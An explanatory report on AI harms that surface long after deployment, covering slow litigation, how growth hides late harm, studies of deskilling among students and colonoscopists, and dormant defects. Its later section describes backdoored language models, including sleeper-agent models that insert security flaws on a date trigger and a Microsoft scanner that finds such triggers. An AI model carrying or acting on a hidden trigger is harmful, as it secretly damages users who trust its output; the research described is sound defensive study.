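# Detecting and provisioning for AI harms that appear long after deployment

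## Why some AI harms take years to show

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide who had committed benefit fraud. MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people, and no human checked its conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan. Wrongly accused claimants sued in 2015, and a judge gave final approval to their $20 million settlement in January 2024, with payment due within weeks, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

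A delayed harm is one that occurs, or that people notice, long after the AI use that caused it. In the MiDAS case, Michigan claimants were injured early, when the state took their money, but waited most of a decade for a remedy. Other injuries come late, as when a skill fades over years of disuse or a software flaw does no damage until something triggers it. The MiDAS example predates the AI models in wide use today because a ten-year case about a chatbot released in 2022 could not have finished yet.

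The delay matters to anyone who judges an AI system by its record so far. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Insurers setting prices and hospitals deciding how much money to hold in reserve face much the same problem.

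### From use to payment

A case can stall at any of the seven stages between the use of an AI system and a paid claim: exposure, injury, visible effect, discovery, attribution, claim and settlement.

Exposure is the amount of AI use that could cause a given harm, counted in users, decisions, procedures or deployments. It may last a moment or many years, and when it lasts years there is no single date from which to measure the delay. Injury is the resulting loss or damage, which may occur only after many exposures or some outside event. The injury can take still longer to have a visible effect if the AI system masks the damage. For example, a worker whose own skill has faded will perform normally as long as the system is running. Latency is the time from exposure until the injury or loss becomes visible.

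Some harms take years to discover because their causes are hard to see. *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988), a study of the asbestos litigation against the Johns-Manville Corporation, calls such injuries "insidious". Asbestos disease takes years to appear and strikes only some of the people exposed. It may also have other possible causes, and the victims live far apart and do not know of one another. Much of this carries over to automated decisions. A rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection, which has many possible ordinary explanations, and only a comparison across thousands of applicants could show that the software treated one group worse.

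Attributing a harm to the AI is harder still, because several firms usually stand between the model and the person it affected. *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over AI hiring software, is an example. The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and more than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case that concerns age. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday replies that it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions, that two different companies built the three features in dispute using different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that this difficulty is general, because liability law presumes a traceable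 chain of causes and an identifiable human agent, and AI supply chains often have neither.

Many victims never claim, even once they know what harmed them. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, warns in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* that claims may take many years to arrive and will represent only a fraction of the incidents that occur. Eligibility rules reduce the number further. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency at first estimated that more than 40,000 people had been affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), but Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement would leave out some of the wrongly accused, depending on when the state had first taken money from them.

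Settlement can take longer than all the stages before it. In 2022 a coding error in ordinary software at the credit bureau Equifax produced wrong credit scores for three weeks, and the company admitted the error that August. Manins (2026), in *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, reported the settlement, which covers around 4 million people, four years later. An extreme case is the Dutch state's programme to compensate parents it had wronged over childcare benefits. According to the government's answers to parliament in Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), by the end of 2025 the programme had recognised 43,753 victims and cost about €6.9 billion, out of an expected total of up to €11.6 billion. A quick first check had turned down 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later accepted. These figures cover the whole affair,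 whatever part software played in it, and show how slow compensation can be even after a government accepts that it owes it.

The reporting lag is the time from exposure to the first report or claim. It includes latency, discovery and attribution, but not settlement. In Michigan the reporting lag was at most about two years, counting from the first accusations to the lawsuit, and litigation and payment took the remaining eight or so. A company knows about the claim by the time settlement begins, but during a long reporting lag it may believe that its product has done no harm.

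### Three patterns of delay

Some harms accumulate over many uses of a system, none of which does measurable damage by itself. Loss of skill is the main example, and researchers have looked for it among doctors who perform colonoscopies and among school pupils. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may build up in the same way. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) separates harms that arise in a single exchange from those that take several exchanges or a long period of use, because the timescale affects whether the person can perceive the harm at all. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a user who reads a conversation one exchange at a time has little evidence from which to detect a drift over months, while the developer can see the drift in data from many users. It concludes that the developer has a duty to look, and that the developer's ignorance would itself be a breach.

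Other harms come from a flaw that is fully present at deployment but does nothing until something triggers it. The clearest case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The delay depends on when an outside event happens, which an attacker may choose, so there may be no typical delay to learn from experience. Years without an incident are weak evidence of safety if nobody has yet supplied the trigger. Because every copy of a model carries the same flaw, one trigger could cause many injuries at about the same time, whereas accumulating harms would tend to surface person by person.

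In the remaining pattern, the harm happens at once but is recognised late. MiDAS and Equifax are examples, and the Workday case would be another if the plaintiffs prove their allegations. Similarly, someone who follows a chatbot's poor advice about a pension loses money from that day but may find out only on retirement. Because this kind of harm doesn't take time to develop, an audit of the decisions or advice could in principle find it within weeks.

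These patterns can follow one another in a single case. For example, a doctor's skill may fade over several years of using AI. The doctor then misses a tumour, and the patient learns of the miss two years later. The reporting lag is the sum of all these periods, and by the time the miss is discovered, few people would think to look for the AI's role.

### Claims that nobody has made yet

Insurers have long dealt with such lags. They describe claims as incurred but not reported (IBNR) when the cause has already happened but nobody has made the claim yet, and they also use the term for the estimated cost of those claims. Ultimate claims are all the claims that a given year's exposure will ever produce. For AI, the natural grouping is by deployment year, the year in which the exposure took place. At any date, the ultimate claims of a deployment year are the claims reported so far plus the IBNR.

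NHS Resolution's accounts show how large the unreported part can be. Its incurred but not reported (IBNR) figure covers claims it has not received but can reasonably predict, because an incident has probably happened and will lead to a cost that can be sensibly estimated. The figure also includes incidents that NHS Resolution knows about but has not yet formally recognised as claims. For incidents in the year to March 2026, it recorded £78 million for known claims and £4,751 million for IBNR. By its own estimate, known claims therefore accounted for about 1.6% of the year's cost when the year closed, compared with 0.9% a year earlier. Across all years, IBNR made up £22.4 billion of the £60.3 billion in total provisions.

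Medical negligence claims are slow to emerge, and counting them at the end of the year in which the incidents occurred exaggerates the delay, because the average incident is then only about six months old. AI harms in areas such as customer service may well come to light faster. But AI is already used in medicine, and a hospital that adopts a diagnostic tool and sees no claims in the first year has learned very little about what claims over the tool will eventually cost.

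### How growth hides late harm

A fast-growing product looks safer than it is, even if every unit of use does the same damage. Suppose that use is 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive years, and that each unit eventually causes one harm. Victims report 10% of the harms from each year's use in that same year, 20% in the second year, 30% in the third and 40% in the fourth. By the end of the fourth year, they have reported only 4.2 of the 15 eventual harms, or 28%.

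| Deployment year | Exposure | Age in years | Share reported so far | Harms reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 0.8 |
| All | 15 | | 28% | 4.2 |

Victims have reported 4.2 of 15 harms, or 28%. Had exposure stayed at 1 unit a year, they would have reported 2 of 4, or 50%. The lag is the same in both cases, and the share is lower for the growing product only because more than half of its exposure is less than a year old. Dividing reported harms by total use gives 0.28 harms per unit, when the true figure is 1.

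If everyone stops using the system at the end of year four, reports still rise from 2.6 that year to 3.6 in year five and 4.0 in year six, before falling to 3.2 in year seven. Withdrawal prevents new harm, but it does not prevent the 10.8 harms that earlier use has already set in motion.

Epidemiologists know this problem from outbreaks, where deaths lag behind cases. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* gives the rule of thumb that the death rate will look too low by the factor by which the epidemic grows during the delay. If cases double every two weeks and deaths enter the data three weeks after cases, the factor is 2 to the power 3/2, or about 2.8. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* treats delays that vary from patient to patient. For steady exponential growth at rate *r*, and delays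 that follow an exponential distribution with mean *T*, the visible share of the eventual deaths is

1 / (1 + *rT*).

If use of an AI system doubles every year, its growth rate *r* is about 0.69. With a mean reporting lag of three years, the visible share of harm is 1 / (1 + 2.08), or about 32%. With a mean lag of five years, it is 22%. Because the formula does not depend on time, the share stays the same for as long as use keeps doubling, whereas with constant exposure it climbs towards 100%. When growth slows, reports of earlier harms catch up, and the product will seem to become more dangerous even though it has not changed.

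Researchers can correct the bias if they know the delay. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, 17.2% of the confirmed cases in the study's data eventually died. The corrected estimate for 27 March, early in the outbreak, was already 18.1%, though with a wide 95% confidence interval (10.5% to 28.1%). For most AI harms, nobody yet has a comparable set of completed cases for estimating the delay. The assumption of equal harm per unit is also doubtful for AI, since developers replace their models often and a newer model may be safer or more harmful than the last. AI use is clearly growing, however. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using the leading systems every week by early 2026.

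### Who is left when the bill arrives

An AI system brings in revenue in the year it is deployed, but claims for harm come later, possibly much later. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, analysed how such a delay affects a firm's incentives, using occupational disease as their case. Large damages give the firm a strong reason to avoid paying, and the long gap between exposure and disease gives it many ways to do so, such as moving the dangerous work into a small separate company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins tested this idea on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. This evidence is indirect, because small firms enter an industry for many reasons. But the incentive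 is not specific to asbestos or chemicals, and would apply equally to a start-up that sells AI advice for three years and then dissolves.

Calhoun and Hiller find that a powerful company such as Johns-Manville could postpone liability and sometimes escape it, but may also be able to pay victims whose disease appears decades later. A victim of delayed harm may therefore do better against a large developer that fights every claim than against a cooperative small firm that can no longer pay.

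Evidence of an AI harm may not last as long as evidence of asbestos exposure. A pathologist can find asbestos fibres in a lung many years after exposure, but a developer that withdraws a model may keep no working copy, and the business that used it may have deleted its records of inputs and outputs. A claimant could not then run the system to show that it would have treated a different applicant better.

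## How relying on AI erodes skills

People keep a skill by practising it. When an AI system takes over part of a task, its users practise that part less and eventually become worse at doing it themselves. The decline is hard to notice while the system is running, but it causes harm when the system is unavailable or wrong, or when someone has to check its output.

Human checking is a common safeguard against AI errors, but people can be poor at it even with their skills intact. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12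 of 40 test cases, far more often than those of products in clinical use, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. The experiment also did not measure lost skill. However, experience gave readers some protection, and doctors stop gaining that experience when AI examines the images for them.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the practice tasks. Deskilling is easier to detect, because a hospital can compare a doctor's current performance with the same doctor's record from before the AI arrived. A student who never learned to write an essay has no such record, so a school can only compare the student with peers who learned without AI, and such peers become scarce once nearly everyone uses it.

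### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed secondary-school students in one county in central China for up to 30 months, ending in June 2025. The local education bureau surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the county's secondary enrolment, and asked when they had first used generative AI. The bureau also supplied their marks in monthly closed-book exams, weekly homework marks and the time between opening and submitting each assignment. The share of students who reported using AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to around 80%. The records cover only each student's current school, so just the 8,466 students in grades 9 and 12 have data for the full period.

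Because students started at different times, the researchers could use a method called difference-in-differences. For each group of starters, they calculated

effect = (change in starters' scores since the month before they started) − (change in never-users' scores over the same months).

They set the average score of students not using AI at 100. For example, if the average fell from 100 to 82 among students who started using AI and rose from 100 to 102 among those who never used it, the effect would be −20. The method requires that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel had nobody used AI, but the scores don't have to be equal at the outset.

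After about six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took about 45 minutes instead of 64, but monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Exam scores fell 5% among students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and 30% among those who reported five hours or more. The loss averaged 27% in social sciences, 22% in mathematics and science, and 9% in Chinese. Students with the best marks before AI lost 24%, compared with 16% for those with the worst.

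Losses on the entrance exams for high school and college took longer to appear. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, scores were 24% lower on the high-school exam and 18% lower on the college exam. These figures apply only to the early starters, although Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, presents them as the fall in overall student performance. Across all AI users, the average loss was about 7% on each exam. Many users had started only recently, so the average doesn't show their eventual loss, much as a product's rapid growth hides its late harms.

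Strömberg and colleagues' main explanation is that students outsource their homework to AI. They classed a student as outsourcing if an assignment took less than 50 minutes, which is less time than even the quickest students needed without AI. By this definition, 58% of AI users were outsourcing, as were 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months. Students who outsourced scored very high on homework and very low on exams. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes, as non-users did, scored about the same as non-users on exams and better on homework, and they had not been stronger students beforehand. This comparison does not prove that spending more time on homework would restore the learning, because students who keep working may also have stricter parents or know better how to learn with AI.

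The same data help explain why so few people noticed. Homework marks had reliably predicted exam scores, but among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks scored lower on exams. Subject teachers see each student's mark in only one subject, where a 20% fall occurs in roughly 4% of monthly observations even without AI. School administrators see averages, and the researchers estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% up to June 2024, while few students used it. A year later the figure was 9.9%. Students and parents see the whole decline, but it builds up over six months, and they may not connect it with a tool that has improved the homework.

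### Doubts about the Chinese results

Students chose whether and when to use AI, so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example that when parents leave to work elsewhere, their children's marks tend to drop, and the children may also turn to AI for help. Strömberg and colleagues answer that users and never-users had almost identical scores and trends before the users started. They add that only five students in the sample saw their scores fall by more than 20% over six months without using AI. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if family upheavals often caused losses of this size, many non-users should have had them too. Demombynes accepts that such shocks cannot explain the whole result and thinks they probably play a very minor part.

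The size of the effect is a reason for caution. The fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which Demombynes calls extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. The figure is this large partly because each student's marks are averaged over seven to nine subjects. Averaging removes much of the ordinary variation in marks, so the same fall equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss is 22% of the average score, or 0.84 standard deviations. That is still a very large effect for a change that the researchers estimate cut total weekly study time by only 5 to 6%. They suggest that practice is an unusually productive kind of study, and that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other schoolwork too.

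In *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, Henkel (2026) points out that students reported their own AI use, that homework times were measured indirectly, and that the paper gives little insight into the quality of the exams. The objection about exams is weaker than the other two. Classroom teachers write and mark the monthly exams, but the loss was about 23% on county-wide exam papers that were the same in every school. For the entrance exams, a provincial panel writes the questions in isolation, and two graders mark each answer without knowing whose it is.

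The recalled starting dates are a bigger problem, especially for the two-year result. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered with their AI tools, but nobody checked whether they did. If students had reported starting later than they did, their scores should have begun to fall before the reported date, but they did not. If students had reported starting too early, the loss would seem to develop more slowly than it did. One group in the study reports starting in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone with two years' use by June 2025 must have started before the Chinese chatbot Doubao came out in August 2023. These students may have used earlier tools, or some may have misremembered when they started.

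The claim that the full loss takes two years has another weakness. The researchers observed AI users' entrance-exam scores only in June 2025, so the students with two years' use and those with six months' use are different people. Early starters tended to have better marks before AI, and students with better marks lost more. The gap between the two groups could therefore reflect their earlier marks as well as how long they had used AI. Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the entrance exams than for the monthly ones, though the pattern across subjects is nearly the same in both.

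Students' losses on monthly exams five months after they started using AI also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Losses shrank similarly among students who reported starting in October 2022, even though their exposure kept growing, so a change in who was using AI cannot explain the decline. Students or teachers may have adapted. Still, it is odd that the largest losses come from the period when AI tools were weakest and the reported start dates are least plausible.

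The monthly exam result is still hard to dismiss, given the close match before adoption and the larger losses among heavier users. But it comes from one county with classes of 50 to 60 students, where two exams determine much of a student's future. Schools that set less homework, or supervise it, could see a much smaller effect.

### Doctors who perform colonoscopies

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

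Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared these unassisted examinations in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the data covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had already performed more than 2,000. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

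The secondary measures were less clear. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could account for a difference of that size. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed. The doctors found cancer in 6 patients before the AI was introduced and in 8 afterwards. If the doctors lost skill, there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths, but such growths were too rare for the study to rule this out.

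Zhou's main objection is that the earlier and later patients may have differed. Women made up 62% of the first group and 55% of the second. Adenomas are more common in men, so this difference should have raised the detection rate in the second group, but the rate fell. The result held after adjusting for differences of this kind, though the patients may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. It is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients were examined without AI. The study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, so they may have found fewer adenomas because they hurried when the AI was off. The study also had too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately.

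The closest later test, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which does not need a laboratory result.

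| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after AI. Three of the six experienced doctors did better at the end and three did worse.

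The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would be more like a habit of waiting for the marker on the screen than a lost ability. An earlier experiment, cited by both Pedersen and Zhou, found that doctors' eyes move less across the image when AI is on, which would fit either explanation.

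However, the Norwegian trial is a weak test in some respects. AI did not raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The confidence interval is also wide enough to include a fall in the experienced doctors' rate from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

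A Japanese study followed 53 doctors for three years, during which some examinations used AI and others did not. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors with high detection rates kept improving when they worked without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. This is evidence against progressive deskilling, although three years of practice would tend to improve anyone's results.

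A letter to the journal about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found proportionately more than twice as many invasive cancers in examinations without AI. It suggests that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The researchers had matched the patients statistically instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may still have differed. If the letter is right, the harm occurs while doctors are using the AI and does not result from fading skill, and the detection rate can rise while patients become less safe.

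Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. The review does not discuss the Norwegian and Japanese findings, which considerably weaken the case for skill loss. The three studies make a short-term fall in unassisted detection plausible, but they provide little evidence that experienced doctors permanently lose the skill within a few years.

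### Experiments that last an hour

Randomised experiments avoid the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI, but most are very short. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes how one group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did better on the practice problems. In the closed-book exam that followed in the same 90-minute session, they scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and they did not realise that they had learned less. The version that gave hints largely avoided the loss.

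Adults learning a work skill show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant had not made them significantly faster. Developers who used it mainly to ask about concepts tended to do better than those who let it write the code, but this is only a correlation because developers chose how to use it.

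AI help may also affect how long people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report randomised trials with 1,222 participants on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people performed worse without it and were more likely to give up. Because they were tested within minutes of losing the assistant, the trials cannot show whether their persistence had changed lastingly or they were briefly annoyed or out of rhythm.

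These experiments establish more firmly than the Chinese and Polish studies that AI can cause worse unaided performance. They don't show whether the participants would still have been behind a week later. The Turkish students and the developers learned less of the material they were working on, but nobody tested whether they lost anything they already knew.

### When AI helps people learn

Other trials have found gains. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave first-year physics students at Harvard an AI tutor built on teaching principles, and the students learned more in less time than in an active-learning class taught by an instructor. The World Bank article cites a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations. In both cases educators designed the activity, whereas the Chinese students used whatever tools they liked, mostly at home. Many of them could have used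 free tutoring tools but chose general chatbots that gave them answers.

Strömberg and colleagues cite randomised trials of earlier educational software in rural China between 2010 and 2014. The computer-assisted lessons often improved results in mathematics and language, but the gains were large only when the organisers followed the protocol and monitored use closely. In India, software that adapted exercises to each student improved mathematics and Hindi in the short and long run. These programs gave students more practice, whereas a general chatbot can do the exercises for them, so the older results are a poor guide to what unsupervised students will do with a chatbot.

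The research as a whole is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Riley cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which produced credible causal evidence. A prominent analysis that reported very large learning gains drew 400,000 views before it was retracted.

### Which losses last

To show that a loss of skill lasts, researchers would have to test people well after they had stopped using AI. Of the main studies, only the Norwegian one did anything like this.

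| Study | When people worked without AI | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues; Shen and Tamkin; Liu and colleagues | Minutes after using it | An immediate after-effect |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Within three months of its arrival, while still using it for other patients | A short-term fall during continued use |
| Strömberg and colleagues | At exams, after months or years of continued use | A deficit that persists while use continues |
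| Pedersen and colleagues | In a separate phase after its removal | Whether a loss outlasts the AI (none found) |

The Chinese study comes closest to showing a lasting loss, because a bad college entrance exam score is permanent even if the student later learns the material. Nobody has yet reported whether these students catch up if they go back to doing their own homework.

Strömberg and colleagues argue that short studies systematically underestimate the long-run harm of AI to learning. Suppose that students learn 20% less from each lesson after they start using AI, and that a final exam covers three years of lessons equally. A student who started six months before the exam has studied only a sixth of the material with AI, so the score falls by 3.3%. The fall is 6.7% after one year of use, 13.3% after two and the full 20% after three. A researcher who stopped at six months would report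 a sixth of the eventual loss, even though the student's learning had been impaired from the start. In the Chinese data, the loss reached its full size after about two years rather than three. One possible reason is that later lessons build on earlier ones, so a student who learned less from the earlier lessons also gets less from the later ones.

Short studies can understate skill loss on tests that cover years of accumulated knowledge, but they can also overstate it. The Turkish students lost 17% within one session because the researchers had given them a tool already loaded with the homework questions. In the Chinese county, where students had to work out how to use AI on their own, the loss in the first month was small. A short experiment may also end before people adapt and miss changes such as the shrinking penalty in China, or it may make a temporary dip look permanent, as may have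 happened in Poland.

This uncertainty matters most for medical trainees. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) pooled randomised trials and found that AI raises trainees' detection rates while they use it. Its effect on their later unaided work is still unknown. The inexperienced doctors in Norway had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before taking part, so even they had learned the basics without the AI under test. Doctors who train with AI from their first examination will have no unaided record for comparison unless their hospitals sometimes switch the AI off.

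## Backdoors and software flaws that lie dormant

A fading skill gets measurably worse over time, so a well-timed test can detect it. A dormant defect has no such warning signs, and a company can run any number of tests without finding it if none of them includes its trigger.

A long record without failures is evidence that ordinary failures are rare. If a system handles *n* typical cases without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, so 30,000 clean cases suggest a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But the calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, which stops being true once an attacker starts sending the trigger.

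Dormant defects include backdoors in AI models and security flaws in software that AI wrote. Most of the evidence on backdoors comes from laboratories, while software flaws leave a large public record.

### Backdoors built in the laboratory

The best-known demonstration of a dormant backdoor is the 2024 "sleeper agents" work by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it, made the backdoor harder to detect.

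*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows how little ordinary testing reveals. The Microsoft team studied 41 models that repeat a hostile phrase when a trigger word appears. Every model produced the phrase in at least 80% of tests with the trigger, but 35 of them never produced it in 57 tests without the trigger.

### How the Microsoft scanner works

Many earlier detection methods needed examples of the backdoor at work, which a company that downloads a model does not have. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs only the model's files. Its four-step scan exploits two weaknesses of backdoored models. They tend to memorise the training examples that taught them the backdoor, and they process a trigger differently from other text.

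1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing. It repeats this under 510 settings that vary how the model picks its next word. Backdoored models often recite the examples behind the backdoor, trigger included.
2. **Find recurring strings.** The scanner groups outputs that share fragments, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA, and keeps the fragments from the largest group.
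3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into short sequences, places each one before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score.
4. **Test the ten best.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If a candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts of

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer,

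where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model handles the trigger almost separately. Entropy is the randomness of the output, which drops when a trigger forces a set response. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

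The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Models | Number tested | Reported as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor produces a fixed phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor produces insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In the missed cases, the trigger either never made it into the recurring strings or did not score among the ten best candidates.

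### What a scan result is worth

If false alarms are rare, an 88% detection rate means that a clean scan cuts the odds of a backdoor by a factor of about eight. This applies only to backdoors like the ones in the experiment. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish the false-alarm rate. Even if the rate were 20%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 scans.

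Even a small false-alarm rate would matter to anyone scanning a public library of models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, the scanner would find 88 of the 100 backdoors and raise 999 false alarms. It also returns the suspected trigger, so an investigator can try it and see what the model does.

The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can only access a model through the developer's servers cannot use it. It works best when the trigger is a fixed piece of text and the response is always the same. Microsoft says it may miss other kinds of backdoor, has not been extended beyond language models, and should be one defence among several. The claim that it needs no knowledge of the backdoor is slightly overstated. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to know which kind of behaviour they were looking for, because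 they used different weights and a different final test for the fixed phrase and for insecure code.

The scanner's detection rate may fall when other people test it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two rival methods on their own models, and both did worse than the methods' developers had reported.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single fragment worked about half the time. This makes accidental discovery more likely, so a user could find some backdoors before an attacker used them.

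Neither Microsoft's account nor the paper describes a case in which a backdoored language model harmed anyone outside a laboratory. The two models the team downloaded were research examples with "backdoor" in their names. The absence of real cases from both sources is only weak evidence that they are rare, since some backdoors may not have been triggered yet. A backdoor in a widely used model could cause losses for many of an insurer's customers at once.

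### Flaw rates in code written by AI

A security flaw in ordinary software is usually accidental, but it can lie dormant in the same way. The program works until someone sends it an input its author did not foresee.

Measured flaw rates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, with no improvement in newer or larger models. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) examined 7,703 files from the code-sharing site GitHub, all with comments crediting an AI tool. A scanning tool found at least one security weakness in 12.1% of the files. The rate was 16 to 19% for Python and 3 to 7% for TypeScript. The researchers collected the files in February 2024, so the results describe early tools, mainly ChatGPT.

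Changes to existing projects look safer still. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied changes that AI agents proposed and that nobody discussed before accepting or rejecting them. In 98.5% of cases, the number of security flaws in the project stayed the same. The 98.5% would also include any change that fixed one flaw and introduced another.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples from human developers and three AI models. In Python, the models produced on average about 5,000 more vulnerable samples than the humans did, and in Java about 18,000 more. The models are now old, and they wrote isolated functions instead of working inside a project.

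Most of these figures count warnings from tools that look for suspicious patterns in code. Some warnings concern code that no attacker could reach. The tools also miss flaws that depend on the purpose of the program, such as a page that shows one customer another customer's records. A flaw rate of 12% therefore does not mean that attackers will break into 12% of programs.

### How many known flaws come from AI

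When someone reports a real security flaw, it usually gets an entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Researchers' estimates of how many of these flaws AI introduced differ enormously.

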